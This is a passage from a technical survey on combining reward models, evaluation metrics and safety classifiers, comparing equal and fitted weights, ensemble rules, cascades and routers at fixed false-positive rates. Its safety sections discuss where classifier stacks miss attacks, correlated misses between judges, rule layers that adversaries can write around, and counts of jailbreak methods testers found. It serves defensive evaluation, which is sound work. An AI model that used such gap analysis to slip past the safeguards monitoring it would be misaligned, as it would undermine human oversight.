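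*BaseReward* combines two reward models for images and text, one built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the other on InternVL3-8B. One formula makes each model's weight proportional to its accuracy on 1,000 examples, and another makes the weight proportional to the model's average score difference, as a measure of confidence. The 1,000 examples come from the training datasets, so the models were probably trained on them.

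| | Average on three multimodal tests | Average on two text tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3-8B alone | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Accuracy weights | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Confidence weights | 80.4 | 77.7 |
| Equal weights | 82.6 | 80.7 |

Equal weights beat both formulas for setting weights from validation data on both kinds of test. *BaseReward* concludes that such formulas have no clear advantage over a plain average, but this holds only for the two it tested.

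Weights proportional to accuracy are nearly equal in a pool of two good models. If one is right on 95% of the examples and the other on 85%, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47. Such a small shift seems unlikely to explain a three-point drop on the text tests, so the two methods may also have scaled the scores differently.

Confidence weights have a worse problem because they depend on the scale of each model's scores. A model whose score differences are twice as large also gets twice the weight, so it has four times the influence unless the developer has rescaled the scores.

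The same weakness appeared in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025). Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and penalises it for moving too far from a *reference model*, usually a copy of the model before training. Wu and Echarghaoui trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model against a weighted mixture of seven references, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

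One formula weighted each reference model by how strongly it distinguished the two responses, whether or not it favoured the right one. Phi-3-Medium distinguished responses most strongly of the seven but was often wrong, so it received most of the weight, and the results were about as poor as those from training against Phi-3 alone. Weights proportional to accuracy worked better, as they did for multimodal reward models in *BaseReward*.

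Training against a single reference worked even better. On a safety dataset, six of the seven references, each used alone, led to higher test accuracy than every mixture. On UltraFeedback, the only exception was a mixture with accuracy weights, and its lead was within the error bars. That result is also uncertain because Wu and Echarghaoui state elsewhere that runs with accuracy weights failed to train on UltraFeedback.

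This is a comparison with single models, but it has limited bearing on combined scores because a reference model restrains training and does not judge the responses. Its accuracy on preference pairs had little correlation with the accuracy of the model trained against it (0.25 on the safety dataset and 0.06 on UltraFeedback). Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that several references pull the model in conflicting directions, a problem that does not arise when a developer adds up the scores of finished reward models. They report no run with equal weights.

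A formula can work well if it uses a property that tracks accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, propose one that needs no preference labels. Their components are ten outputs of a single 8-billion-parameter network, each trained to predict how well a response follows one safety rule, such as avoiding discrimination. A larger language model supplied the ratings for training, on about 70,000 pairs of responses. The weight on rule $k$ is

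$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

where $H_k$ is the *entropy* of the rule's ratings, which is higher when they spread more evenly over the possible values, and $\tau$ is set to 2. If two rules differ in entropy by 1, the one with lower entropy gets 1.65 times the weight.

Li and colleagues chose this formula because, across their ten rules, entropy correlated at −0.93 with accuracy on human preferences. On the safety part of RewardBench, their weights scored 88.5%, against 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a trained gate like the one in ArmoRM. Averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy gave 87.3%, so most of the benefit came from giving less influence to a few poor rules. The three-point gain over equal weights is about 22 of 740 pairs, 17 of them in one of the five safety tasks.

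The theory behind the formula is less convincing than the result. Li and colleagues prove that a rule with maximal entropy gets almost no weight when the weights are fitted, but the proof assumes what it needed to show, that such a rule rates good responses no higher than bad ones. Ratings can be both varied and accurate. A rule that correctly gives half of all responses 0 and the rest 1 has an entropy of 0.69, so it would get less weight than a rule that gives every response 1, which has an entropy of 0 but cannot rank anything. Li and colleagues reply that a capable judge would rarely give constant ratings. That seems reasonable for their ten rules, but a developer with a different pool should check the correlation before relying on it.

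Their single-rule score, 76.4%, is an average over rules picked at random, so it does not show how well the best rule would have done. They also did not compare against ten fixed weights fitted to the preference labels, though the 70,000 pairs would have been more than enough to fit them.

### Components of similar strength

Results for separate tests are more informative than averages over several, because the relative strength of two components can change from test to test. The two reward models in *BaseReward* are equally accurate on one benchmark and 7.5 points apart on another:

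| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Equal weights | Gain over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 79.9 | 79.9 | 83.4 | +3.5 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 90.6 | 87.8 | 92.9 | +2.3 |
| RewardBench (text) | 80.9 | 86.0 | 85.8 | −0.2 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 72.6 | 66.7 | 71.5 | −1.1 |
| RM-Bench (text) | 68.7 | 76.2 | 75.7 | −0.5 |

The plain average wins when the models are within three points of each other and loses when the gap is five points or more. The result in the second row is the least certain because the benchmark is small, and the gain of 2.3 points is only about four pairs.

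The accuracies in the table also imply rough correlations of 0.36 to 0.62 between the models' errors, similar to those Kohli measured between language-model judges. This estimate assumes that errors are normally distributed, the models' scores are on comparable scales, and the true difference in quality is the same for every pair.

With those correlations, the formula for the best weight gives a rough estimate of what fitting could have added. On RM-Bench, a weight of about 0.77 on InternVL would raise accuracy to about 77.5%, compared with 76.2% for InternVL alone and 75.7% for the average. Fitted weights would reach about 86.7% on RewardBench and 73.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. So they could probably have beaten the better model on all three tests where equal weights lost to it, though by 1.3 points at most. No single set of weights would do this on all three, because RM-Bench and RewardBench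 need most of the weight on InternVL and Multimodal RewardBench needs most of it on Qwen. A developer would have to fit separate weights for text and for images.

Combining even closely related models can improve results when neither is much better than the other. For its final system, *BaseReward* combines reward models built on Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, both trained on the same data. On VL-RewardBench, the two models scored 78.5% and 82.2% separately and 84.4% together.

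Translation metrics are an example with more components. They score a machine translation, usually by comparing it with a human one, and the strongest are neural networks trained on human ratings. Winata and colleagues fitted the metrics' weights on about 150,000 rated translations from 2020 to 2022 and tested them on data from 2023. They scored each method by averaging several correlations and ranking accuracies against human ratings. The best single metric within the size limit scored 0.817, the fitted weights 0.819, equal weights 0.824 and boosted trees 0.825.

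Equal weights may have had a slight advantage, because the fit aimed to rank individual translations correctly, while the test measure also covers the ranking of whole translation systems. But on the part of the test closest to what the fit optimised, equal and fitted weights both averaged 0.580 over three language pairs. Estimation error can't explain the tie, because there were so many rated translations. The weights that worked best on the older data were probably no better than equal weights on the newer translations, so the forecast combination puzzle appears here even with plenty of labels.

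Anugraha and colleagues entered a similar blend in the 2024 competition for translation metrics, where it scored 0.725 and the best rival scored 0.721. The fit kept three metrics, with weights of 1.00, 0.27 and 0.21. Fitting separate weights for each language pair did not improve the result (0.723 against 0.724 for one shared set). The rival was a newer version of the blend's main component, so blending made up for a year of progress on that component. The results do not include an equal-weights version, so the fitted weights may not be the reason for the blend's score.

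### One component far ahead of the rest

If one component is much better than the others, equal weights are a bad choice and fitting comes close to selection. Winata and colleagues had such a pool of 17 scores for judging summaries. Most were older measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference. Two were much stronger: G-Eval, which prompts GPT-4 to grade the summary, and UniEval, a smaller language model trained for evaluation. The researchers fitted separate weights for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance on 510 summaries and tested them on another 1,190.

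| | Average Kendall correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| G-Eval alone | 0.422 |
| UniEval alone | 0.362 |
| Fitted weights on all 17 scores | 0.433 |
| Fitted weights on G-Eval and UniEval only | 0.437 |

The other 15 scores added nothing to the two strong ones. For fluency, the fit gave all the weight to G-Eval, so it matched G-Eval's correlation of 0.409. Blending helped most for coherence, the only quality for which the pool had two strong scores. G-Eval alone reached 0.429 there and UniEval 0.413, while a blend of two components reached 0.461.

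The equal-weights baseline in this experiment scored only 0.151, but it is not certain which components it includes. Winata and colleagues report the same running time for it as for the full pool with G-Eval, so it probably contains all 17. If it does, its correlation is almost two-thirds lower than that of G-Eval alone. If it contains only the older measures, it should be compared with their fitted blend without the language-model scores, which reached 0.174.

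The best single judge of Kohli's nine language-model judges also beat both the majority vote and the combination with weights derived from the error correlations, on RewardBench and on AlphaNLI.

Those weights were calculated from a correlation matrix, which contains no information about how often each judge is wrong, so they could not favour a judge for being more accurate. Logistic regression fitted to the labels could, and on RewardBench it would probably put most of the weight on the best judge. No one has tested whether the fitted combination would beat that judge by enough to justify eight more evaluations of every output.

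### Many weak components

Fitted weights have their clearest advantage when every component in the pool is weak and the components measure different things. Winata and colleagues tested such a pool on a second set of summaries, with 1,035 for fitting and 2,415 for testing. The pool again consisted mainly of older measures, this time without G-Eval or UniEval.

| | Faithfulness | Coherence | Consistency |
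|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score on the test data | 0.330 | 0.280 | 0.342 |
| Equal weights | 0.226 | 0.234 | 0.328 |
| Fitted weights | 0.356 | 0.308 | 0.383 |

Fitted weights beat the best single component on all three qualities, even though that component was chosen using the test data. Equal weights did worse than that component on all three, because most components are useful for some qualities and useless for others. For example, SummaQA, which checks whether a summary contains the answers to questions about the original text, has a correlation of 0.330 with faithfulness and −0.003 with coherence. An equal-weight average has to include SummaQA when scoring coherence, but fitted weights can leave it out.

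A pool like this also needs enough labels. For question answering, Winata and colleagues combined measures of word overlap with the separate outputs of ArmoRM and fitted weights to datasets of very different sizes:

| Dataset | Examples for fitting | Fitted weights | Equal weights | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4,528 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.517 |
| TriviaQA | 2,906 | 0.448 | 0.405 | 0.435 |
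| NarrativeQA | 150 | 0.586 | 0.564 | 0.586 |
| SemEval | 90 | 0.464 | 0.487 | 0.521 |

On the three larger datasets, the fit matched or slightly beat the best single score and did much better than equal weights. On SemEval, where it had only 90 examples to learn from, it did worse than both. Five of the 12 components it kept for SemEval are ArmoRM outputs that rate computer code for qualities such as readability and style. SemEval asks questions about everyday stories, so those outputs can only have matched the 90 examples by chance, and a developer who looked at the weights would have had good reason to distrust them. How much worse the fit did is uncertain, because the test set has only 210 examples.

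Reducing the pool before fitting can remove components that matter on other data. Winata and colleagues fitted weights to 11 measures of image captions on one dataset and tested them on another, then swapped the datasets. The blend of all 11 reached correlations of 0.638 and 0.298, ahead of the best single measure on each test dataset (0.603 and 0.292). When they first kept only the five measures that did best on the fitting data, the blend fell to 0.560 and 0.246, below the best single measure both times. On new captions from the dataset used for fitting, the same reduction lowered the correlation by only 0.009 on the larger dataset, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen little wrong with the smaller pool.

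## How the choice differs for safety classifiers

A reward model ranks responses, but a safety classifier decides whether to block each exchange, and nearly all the exchanges it checks are harmless. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful exchanges with a false-positive rate of 0.5% blocks 80 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. Developers therefore cap the false-positive rate and try to catch as many harmful exchanges as they can within that limit. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the classifiers they blended to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

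Accuracy is a poor measure for choosing weights here. On that service, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, while the one that catches 80 harmful exchanges is only 99.5% accurate.

The area under the curve (AUC) is better but can still be misleading. It equals the catch rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 0.5% make up only 1/200 of that range. In an invented example, classifiers A and B have normally distributed scores and independent errors. On harmless items, both classifiers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On harmful items, A's scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, while B's have mean 3.5 and standard deviation 2.

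| | AUC | Harmful items caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.983 | 46% |
| B alone | 0.941 | 58% |
| Equal weights | 0.993 | 83% |
| Weights with the highest AUC (0.68 on A, 0.32 on B) | 0.996 | 81% |
| Weights that catch the most at 0.1% (0.57 on A, 0.43 on B) | 0.995 | 84% |

Selecting by AUC picks classifier A and loses 12 points of catch rate. Fitting weights to AUC loses only about two points because the blend still uses both classifiers, but that loss makes the blend worse than equal weights.

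*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in real detectors that look for signs of an attack in a language model's internal activations or gradients. Some had a high AUC but caught few attacks of a particular type at a low false-positive rate. The paper recommends reporting the catch rate for each type of attack at a stated false-positive rate, with AUC as a supplement.

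A developer can fit weights directly to the operating point. For each candidate set of weights, the developer scores the harmless items with the blend, sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of them score above it, and counts the harmful items above that threshold. Logistic regression is a reasonable way to find candidates. The validation data can contain a far higher proportion of harmful items than real traffic does, because changing the mix mainly shifts the regression's intercept, which the new threshold replaces.

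### Five rules for combining classifiers

The blend described so far applies one threshold to a weighted score. The developer can instead give each classifier its own threshold and flag an item if any classifier flags it, only if all do, or if a majority do. Another option is a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute handles the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a classifier that needs more.

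For example, two classifiers might each have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, with one catching 80% of harmful items and the other 70%. If their errors are independent, the "any flags" rule catches 94% of harmful items (1 − 0.2 × 0.3), with a false-positive rate of about 1.0%. The "both flag" rule catches 56%, with a false-positive rate of 0.0025%. A majority vote needs a third classifier. If it performs like the weaker one and its errors are also independent, the vote catches 83%, with a false-positive rate of 0.0075%.

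These figures depend heavily on independence. If the second classifier catches nothing that the first misses, "any flags" still catches only 80%, and its false-positive rate can still be as high as 1.0%. For cases in between, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of harmful items that both classifiers miss:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

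Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between misses. With miss rates of 20% and 30%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 6% to 15%. The correlation cannot exceed 0.76 in this example, because at that value the second classifier misses every item the first one misses.

### Comparing rules at the same false-positive rate

Some of the apparent gain from "any flags" comes from flagging more items. If scores on harmful and harmless items follow normal distributions with the same spread, the first classifier alone can catch 86% of harmful items once the developer lowers its threshold to allow 1.0% false positives. So 6 of the 14 points gained by adding the second classifier were available without it. If the second classifier catches nothing new but adds its own false positives, the pair catches 80%, which is worse than the 86% the first classifier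 could reach alone.

A fair comparison resets the thresholds until every rule has the same overall false-positive rate. The table does this at 0.5%, with both classifiers given the same individual false-positive rate under the "any" and "both" rules:

| Rule | Caught if errors are independent | Caught if scores have an error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 80% | 80% |
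| Any flags | 90% | 83% |
| Both flag | 92% | 84% |
| Weighted score | 98% | 88% |

"Both flag" looked worst at the original thresholds but does slightly better than "any flags" here, because its very low false-positive rate allowed much lower thresholds. The weighted score does best because it uses the size of each score. It can flag an item that both classifiers score fairly high but below their thresholds, which "any flags" would miss, and an item that one classifier scores very high and the other just below its threshold, which "both flag" would miss.

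A weighted score can do worse than flagging an item whenever any classifier flags it if each classifier covers a different kind of harm. Suppose one detects only fraud and the other only hate speech, and each scores its own kind of harmful item 3.5 standard deviations above harmless ones on average. With independent errors and equal numbers of the two kinds, the "any flags" rule catches 76% of harmful items at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while an equally weighted score catches 46% at the same rate. The weighted score catches fewer because one of the two scores is only noise on any harmful item, and adding it makes the other score's signal harder to detect. "Any flags" is therefore a sensible rule for classifiers that cover different harms, and a weighted score is sensible for classifiers that judge the same kind of harm.

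Published results often compare classifiers at different false-positive rates. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested systems that detect prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow someone else's instructions. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a false-positive rate of 14.4%. In a million prompts containing 1,000 injections, Lakera Guard would catch 35 more injections than PIGuard but flag about 141,000 more harmless prompts. Lakera Guard ranks higher on catch rate alone, but PIGuard would be the better choice for nearly any service.

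F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flagged items that are harmful. It depends on how common harmful items are in the test data, so it does not solve the problem. A classifier with an 80% catch rate and a 0.5% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.89 if half the items are harmful and 0.24 if one in a thousand is harmful.

Some classifiers cannot be adjusted to a chosen false-positive rate. A language model that only answers "safe" or "unsafe" has one operating point, so the developer has to adjust the other classifiers to match its false-positive rate.

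### What real stacks catch together

The most informative measurements of how often two safeguards miss the same harmful action come from work on software agents. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) collected verdicts on 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as database commands, from four language-model judges and a layer of 174 text-matching rules. A safeguard should block 560 of these actions. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their misses were independent, they would both have missed 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2%. That implies a correlation of 0.43, close to what Kohli found between judges. The rule layer missed 13.4% on its own, but it and one judge both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what we would expect if their misses were independent.

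This result supports combining different kinds of classifier, with two reservations. The rule layer would have added much less on a set of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which its rules did not cover. It missed 53% of the actions it should have blocked in that set. The test also didn't include an adversary who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

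A component's individual performance did not reliably predict how much it added to the stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. A developer deciding whether to add a component should therefore count the harmful items it catches that the current stack misses, while holding the stack's overall false-positive rate fixed.

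Blocking an action whenever either of two judges flags it also combines their false alarms. The two judges that each missed 10.5% raised false alarms on 18 and 16 of the 379 harmless actions, so together they would have a false-positive rate between 4.7% and 9.0%, depending on how many of those alarms overlap. Versions of one model can also have very different operating points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of the 560 actions and raised 76 false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised 4.

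When a judge can also answer "review", its miss rate depends on how those answers are counted. One judge sent 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those actions count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. The 1.4% figure applies only where someone is available to review the actions before they run.

A stack of many safeguards can refuse far more harmless prompts than any one of them does alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, any of which could block a prompt, and tested them on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The worst single safeguard refused 39% of the prompts, and 60% were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested separately. The assembled stack refused 83%, more than the 81% expected if their errors were independent. Some safeguards alter the prompt before passing it on, so later ones receive different text than they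 did when tested alone. Separate tests can therefore underestimate the false-positive rate of safeguards run in sequence.

### Routers and cascades

In a cascade, the developer sets two thresholds on the cheap classifier's score $s$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases}\text{allow} & \text{if } s \le t_0\\ \text{the costly classifier's decision} & \text{if } t_0 < s < t_1\\ \text{block} & \text{if } s \ge t_1\end{cases}$$

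The second classifier does not run on items that score below $t_0$, so it cannot catch any harmful ones among them. If the weaker classifier in the worked example comes first and sends 5.5% of harmless items to the second, it sends 93% of harmful ones under the same normal assumption. The cascade can then catch at most 93% of harmful items, however good the second classifier is. Without the upper threshold, this cascade is the "both flag" rule with a lenient threshold on the first classifier.

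*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested such a cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage was a probe on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the second, which takes more compute, was a prompted language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the prompted model, the probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks. The probe missed more attacks than Flash in conversations with several turns (26% versus 14%) but fewer in very long prompts (3% versus 6%).

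Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either classifier alone. However, the error bars are wide and overlap, and Kramár and colleagues used the test results to pick the best share to send, which slightly favours the cascade.

Their weighted error, an alternative to a fixed cap, counts a percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a percentage point of missed attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, missing one attack counts the same as blocking about 1,000 harmless requests. This ratio changes with the share of requests that are attacks, so a developer should calculate it for their own service before adopting the weights.

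A router also chooses between a small and a large classifier, but it learns which items need the large one. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) paired the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3. They compared each model with an *oracle* on the test set of WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts and responses. The oracle uses the true labels to switch to the large model only when the small one is wrong and the large one is right.

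| | F1 | Items sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.670 | 0% |
| Large model | 0.705 | 100% |
| Oracle | 0.810 | 5.1% |

The oracle is right whenever either model is, and it beats the large model by more than 10 points. So the small model must be right on many items that the large one gets wrong, which a combination rule could exploit. But the oracle can't be deployed because it requires the answers in advance, so its score of 0.810 is a ceiling for choosing between the two models' decisions.

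The actual router is a small network that takes the small model's last-layer features as input and predicts whether an item belongs to that 5%. Lee and colleagues compared it with a simpler rule that uses the large model when the small one is uncertain, meaning that its probability of harm is between 11% and 89%. The router identified the right items with an average F1 of 0.50 over six datasets, compared with 0.35 for the uncertainty rule, though the uncertainty rule did better on OpenAI's moderation dataset (0.42 to 0.35). The small model's uncertainty doesn't show whether the large model would do better, which is what the router learns to predict.

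Even so, the router judged harm only about as well as the large model. It saved time but closed little of the gap between the large model and the oracle. The comparison omits a weighted sum of the two models' scores. It also measures F1 at a fixed threshold, so it does not show which rule has the highest recall under a cap on false positives.

### Probes combined with a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared systems at a fixed false-positive rate, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A blend of a probe and a small fine-tuned classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Although the blend's weight was tuned on the test data, this is still the best direct evidence that a weighted score can beat selection for safety classifiers. The blend also takes less compute to run than the pair of fine-tuned classifiers it outperformed.

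Anthropic's tests of complete systems are harder to interpret. Its 2025 design used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues compared their own version of this design with three newer systems by paying testers to look for ways past each. The table shows how many methods got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Successful methods found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
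|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a blend of probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The second row suggests that one classifier that sees the full context can have fewer misses and fewer false positives than two that each see part of it. But the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally robust, testers would find two or fewer of the 15 methods in the second about a quarter of the time. If the final system were no more robust than the earlier cascade, testers would find one method or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The systems also guarded different models and refused different shares of traffic. The controlled comparison at 0.1% is therefore much better evidence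 for blending than the production record.

### Searching for a merged classifier

O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, used fitted weights to combine the classifiers' parameters instead of their scores. They merged small classifiers trained on single safety policies with others trained on many policies, using non-negative weights that sum to one. They searched for these weights and for which parts of the networks to merge, such as the attention layers only.

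Each set of weights produces a new merged network that the developer has to run on the validation data, so trying thousands of sets is much slower than reweighting stored scores. To reduce the number of trials, O'Neill and colleagues used *Thompson sampling*, which keeps a probability distribution for each weight. It draws a set of weights at random from these distributions, measures the merged network's F1, and shifts the distributions toward weights that scored well.

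The best merged models scored an average of 21.6 F1 points higher than GPT-4o on seven public datasets and 29.9 points higher than Aegis-LlamaGuard, an openly available safety classifier. These gains are weak evidence about the effect of merging, because the components had trained on data made for the tasks and may have beaten the outside models before being merged. The relevant comparison for a developer is between the merged network and its best component at the same false-positive rate.

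### Validation data for weights and thresholds

The number of harmful items limits how precisely a developer can compare rules. With 200 harmful items, an 80% catch rate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Testing two rules on the same items makes the comparison more precise, but if the rules disagree on 10% of the harmful items, the standard error of the difference is still about 2.2 points. Reducing it to one point takes about 1,000 harmful items. In the invented example with A and B, the best weights caught less than one point more than equal weights, so 200 harmful items would give no reliable reason to prefer the best weights. The gain from adding a second classifier in that example was large enough to detect easily.

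The number of harmless examples limits how precisely the developer can set the threshold. If the false-positive rate is capped at 0.1%, only 10 of 10,000 harmless items lie above the threshold, and the true rate could easily be 0.07% or 0.13%. Getting within about 10% of the target takes around 100,000 harmless items. These are easy to collect because ordinary traffic is almost entirely harmless and needs little labelling. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, harmful items make up at most a tenth of those above a 0.1% threshold.

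The harmless items also have to resemble the traffic the classifier will face. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 curated instructions and tested them on real users' prompts. One detector's actual rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it was monitoring. Ensembles have the same problem. *GuardNet* (2026), which averages the outputs of three small attack detectors and flags anything above 0.65, reports that its performance depends strongly on the validation data used to set that threshold.

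Prompt length alone can make a threshold unreliable. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on validation data with no very long prompts, and one of their probes flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts but 82% of ordinary long ones. A developer who combines such a probe with another classifier should reset the threshold on recent traffic, including long prompts, even if the weights stay the same.

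## What selection and blending cost to fit and to run

Most reward models are full language models that must read the whole prompt and response, so they cannot save computation the way a probe does. A developer who wants to use several of them needs compute to score the validation data, search for the weights and run the result. Selection and blending take nearly the same compute to set up, but a blend can take many times more to run.

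### Scoring the validation data

Selecting one model and fitting weights both require every component to score both responses in every validation pair. With $n$ pairs and $M$ components, that takes $2nM$ evaluations, or 20,000 for 1,000 pairs and 10 components. Equal weights need at most a small sample of scores for rescaling.

A reward model scores a finished response in a single pass through the network, which takes much less computation than writing the response one token at a time, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. Reward models that score each step of a solution may need several passes. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a grade needs more computation because it has to generate that text.

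### Searching for the weights

Once the scores for $n$ pairs and $M$ components are in a table, selection only requires comparing $M$ averages. Fitting the weights by gradient descent takes about $2nM$ multiplications per step. With 1,000 pairs and 10 components, a thousand steps take 20 million multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second.

Exhaustive search grows much faster. If the weights are non-negative, sum to one and move in steps of 0.05, the developer has 20 units of weight to divide among $M$ components, and the number of ways to do so is

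$$\binom{20 + M - 1}{M - 1}$$

If the weights sum to 1 and are searched in steps of 0.05, eight components have 888,030 possible combinations. Testing them all on 1,000 pairs takes about 7 billion multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds. With 20 components there are 69 billion combinations, and testing them could take days. The number of subsets also grows quickly, from 1,048,575 non-empty subsets for 20 components to about a trillion for 40. A convex fit or greedy selection avoids these exhaustive searches.

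Winata and colleagues timed each step for their pool of 17 scores for summaries, on a machine with one graphics processor (GPU). They searched for the weights by Bayesian optimisation. The times are in minutes:

| | Scoring 510 summaries for fitting | Searching for weights | Scoring 1,190 test summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, selected from all 17 | 66 | almost none | 120 |
| Blend of G-Eval and UniEval | 53 | 3 | 123 |
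| Blend of all 17 | 66 | 11 | 155 |
| Blend of the 14 scores not based on language models | 13 | 7 | 31 |

The 53 minutes in the second row leave out the time needed to discover that G-Eval and UniEval were the best two. Even for the largest blend, the search took only 14% of the set-up time. Most of those 11 minutes probably went into the Gaussian process that proposes new weights, because a weighted sum of 17 stored scores takes almost no time to compute. (The accompanying text attributes the 11 minutes to boosted trees, but the table of timings gives those about 6.)

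Adding UniEval to G-Eval increased the running time by less than 3% and improved agreement with human ratings. The other 15 scores added another 26% to the running time without improving agreement further. Running everything in parallel would only cut the full blend's time from 155 minutes to about 120, because G-Eval alone takes that long.

### Running the result

Suppose a developer keeps $k$ of the $M$ components and uses them to score $N$ new responses. If every component costs the same, the total number of evaluations is

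$$2nM + kN$$

In reinforcement learning, $N$ is usually far larger than $n$. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained a language model for 15 passes over a set of about 20,000 prompts. With one response per prompt in each pass, that makes 300,000 responses to score. For 1,000 validation pairs and a pool of 10, the totals would be:

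| | Evaluations to set up | Evaluations to run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 20,000 | 300,000 | 320,000 |
| Blend of 3 components | 20,000 | 900,000 | 920,000 |
| Blend of all 10 | 20,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,020,000 |
| Equal weights | almost none | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

A component that is affordable on validation data can be too expensive to use in training. Winata and colleagues paid about $82 to run G-Eval on their summaries, or roughly five cents each. Scoring 300,000 responses at that price would cost about $14,500.

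Components also differ in size. The next table compares one 8-billion-parameter model, a blend of four such models, and one 70-billion-parameter model. The memory figures cover only the parameters, at two bytes each.

| | Parameters used per scored response | Memory | Computation relative to one 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8B model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| Four 8B models | 32 billion | 64 GB | 4 |
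| One 70B model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 8.75 |

The four smaller models can run on four separate GPUs, and the blend then takes about as long as its slowest component. Running them one after another on one GPU takes four times as long. The 70B model needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, which have to exchange data throughout the calculation, whereas the smaller models each send one number at the end. For this reason, Winata and colleagues limited their components to sizes that fit on one 48 GB GPU.

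Scoring is only part of the computation in training. A pass through a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a training update takes about six. Suppose an 8B language model writes a response (2), a reference copy processes the response to limit drift (2), one 8B reward model scores it (2), and the developer updates the language model once (6). The total is 12 operations per token for each of the language model's parameters. Adding three more 8B reward models raises the total to 18, or 50% more. Replacing the single 8B reward model with a 70B one raises it to 27.5, more than double. Training time probably increases by less, because writing text token by token uses a GPU inefficiently.

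Memory can be the tighter limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) could not run reinforcement learning with three separate 7B reward models because all three had to be loaded into memory at once (*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*).

A developer with computation to spare could also use a larger reward model. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped as the reward models grew to 1.3 billion parameters, so the gains from ensembling and from size can add up. That result does not show which is the better use of a fixed computing budget. On RewardBench, a single model with 27 billion parameters slightly outscored Winata and colleagues' blend, which has 35 billion.

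### Dropping components

A component with a weight of 0.05 takes as much compute to run as one with a weight of 0.5, so only weights of exactly zero save compute. The lasso and greedy selection both produce such weights. Reducing Winata and colleagues' RewardBench blend from six models to three cut the parameters from 35 billion to 23 billion and lowered the score from 93.5 to 92.8, just below URM alone.

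That smaller blend kept the components that did best individually, but it seems safer to drop components according to what they add to the combination. For their boosted trees, Winata and colleagues repeatedly fitted the model and removed the component that contributed least. In the test that fitted caption measures on one dataset and applied them to another, trees with five components chosen this way had an average correlation of 0.467, compared with 0.443 for trees with the five individually best measures and 0.449 for trees with all 11. The differences are small but plausible, because a measure that does poorly alone may correct an error that the better ones share.

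### Sharing one base model

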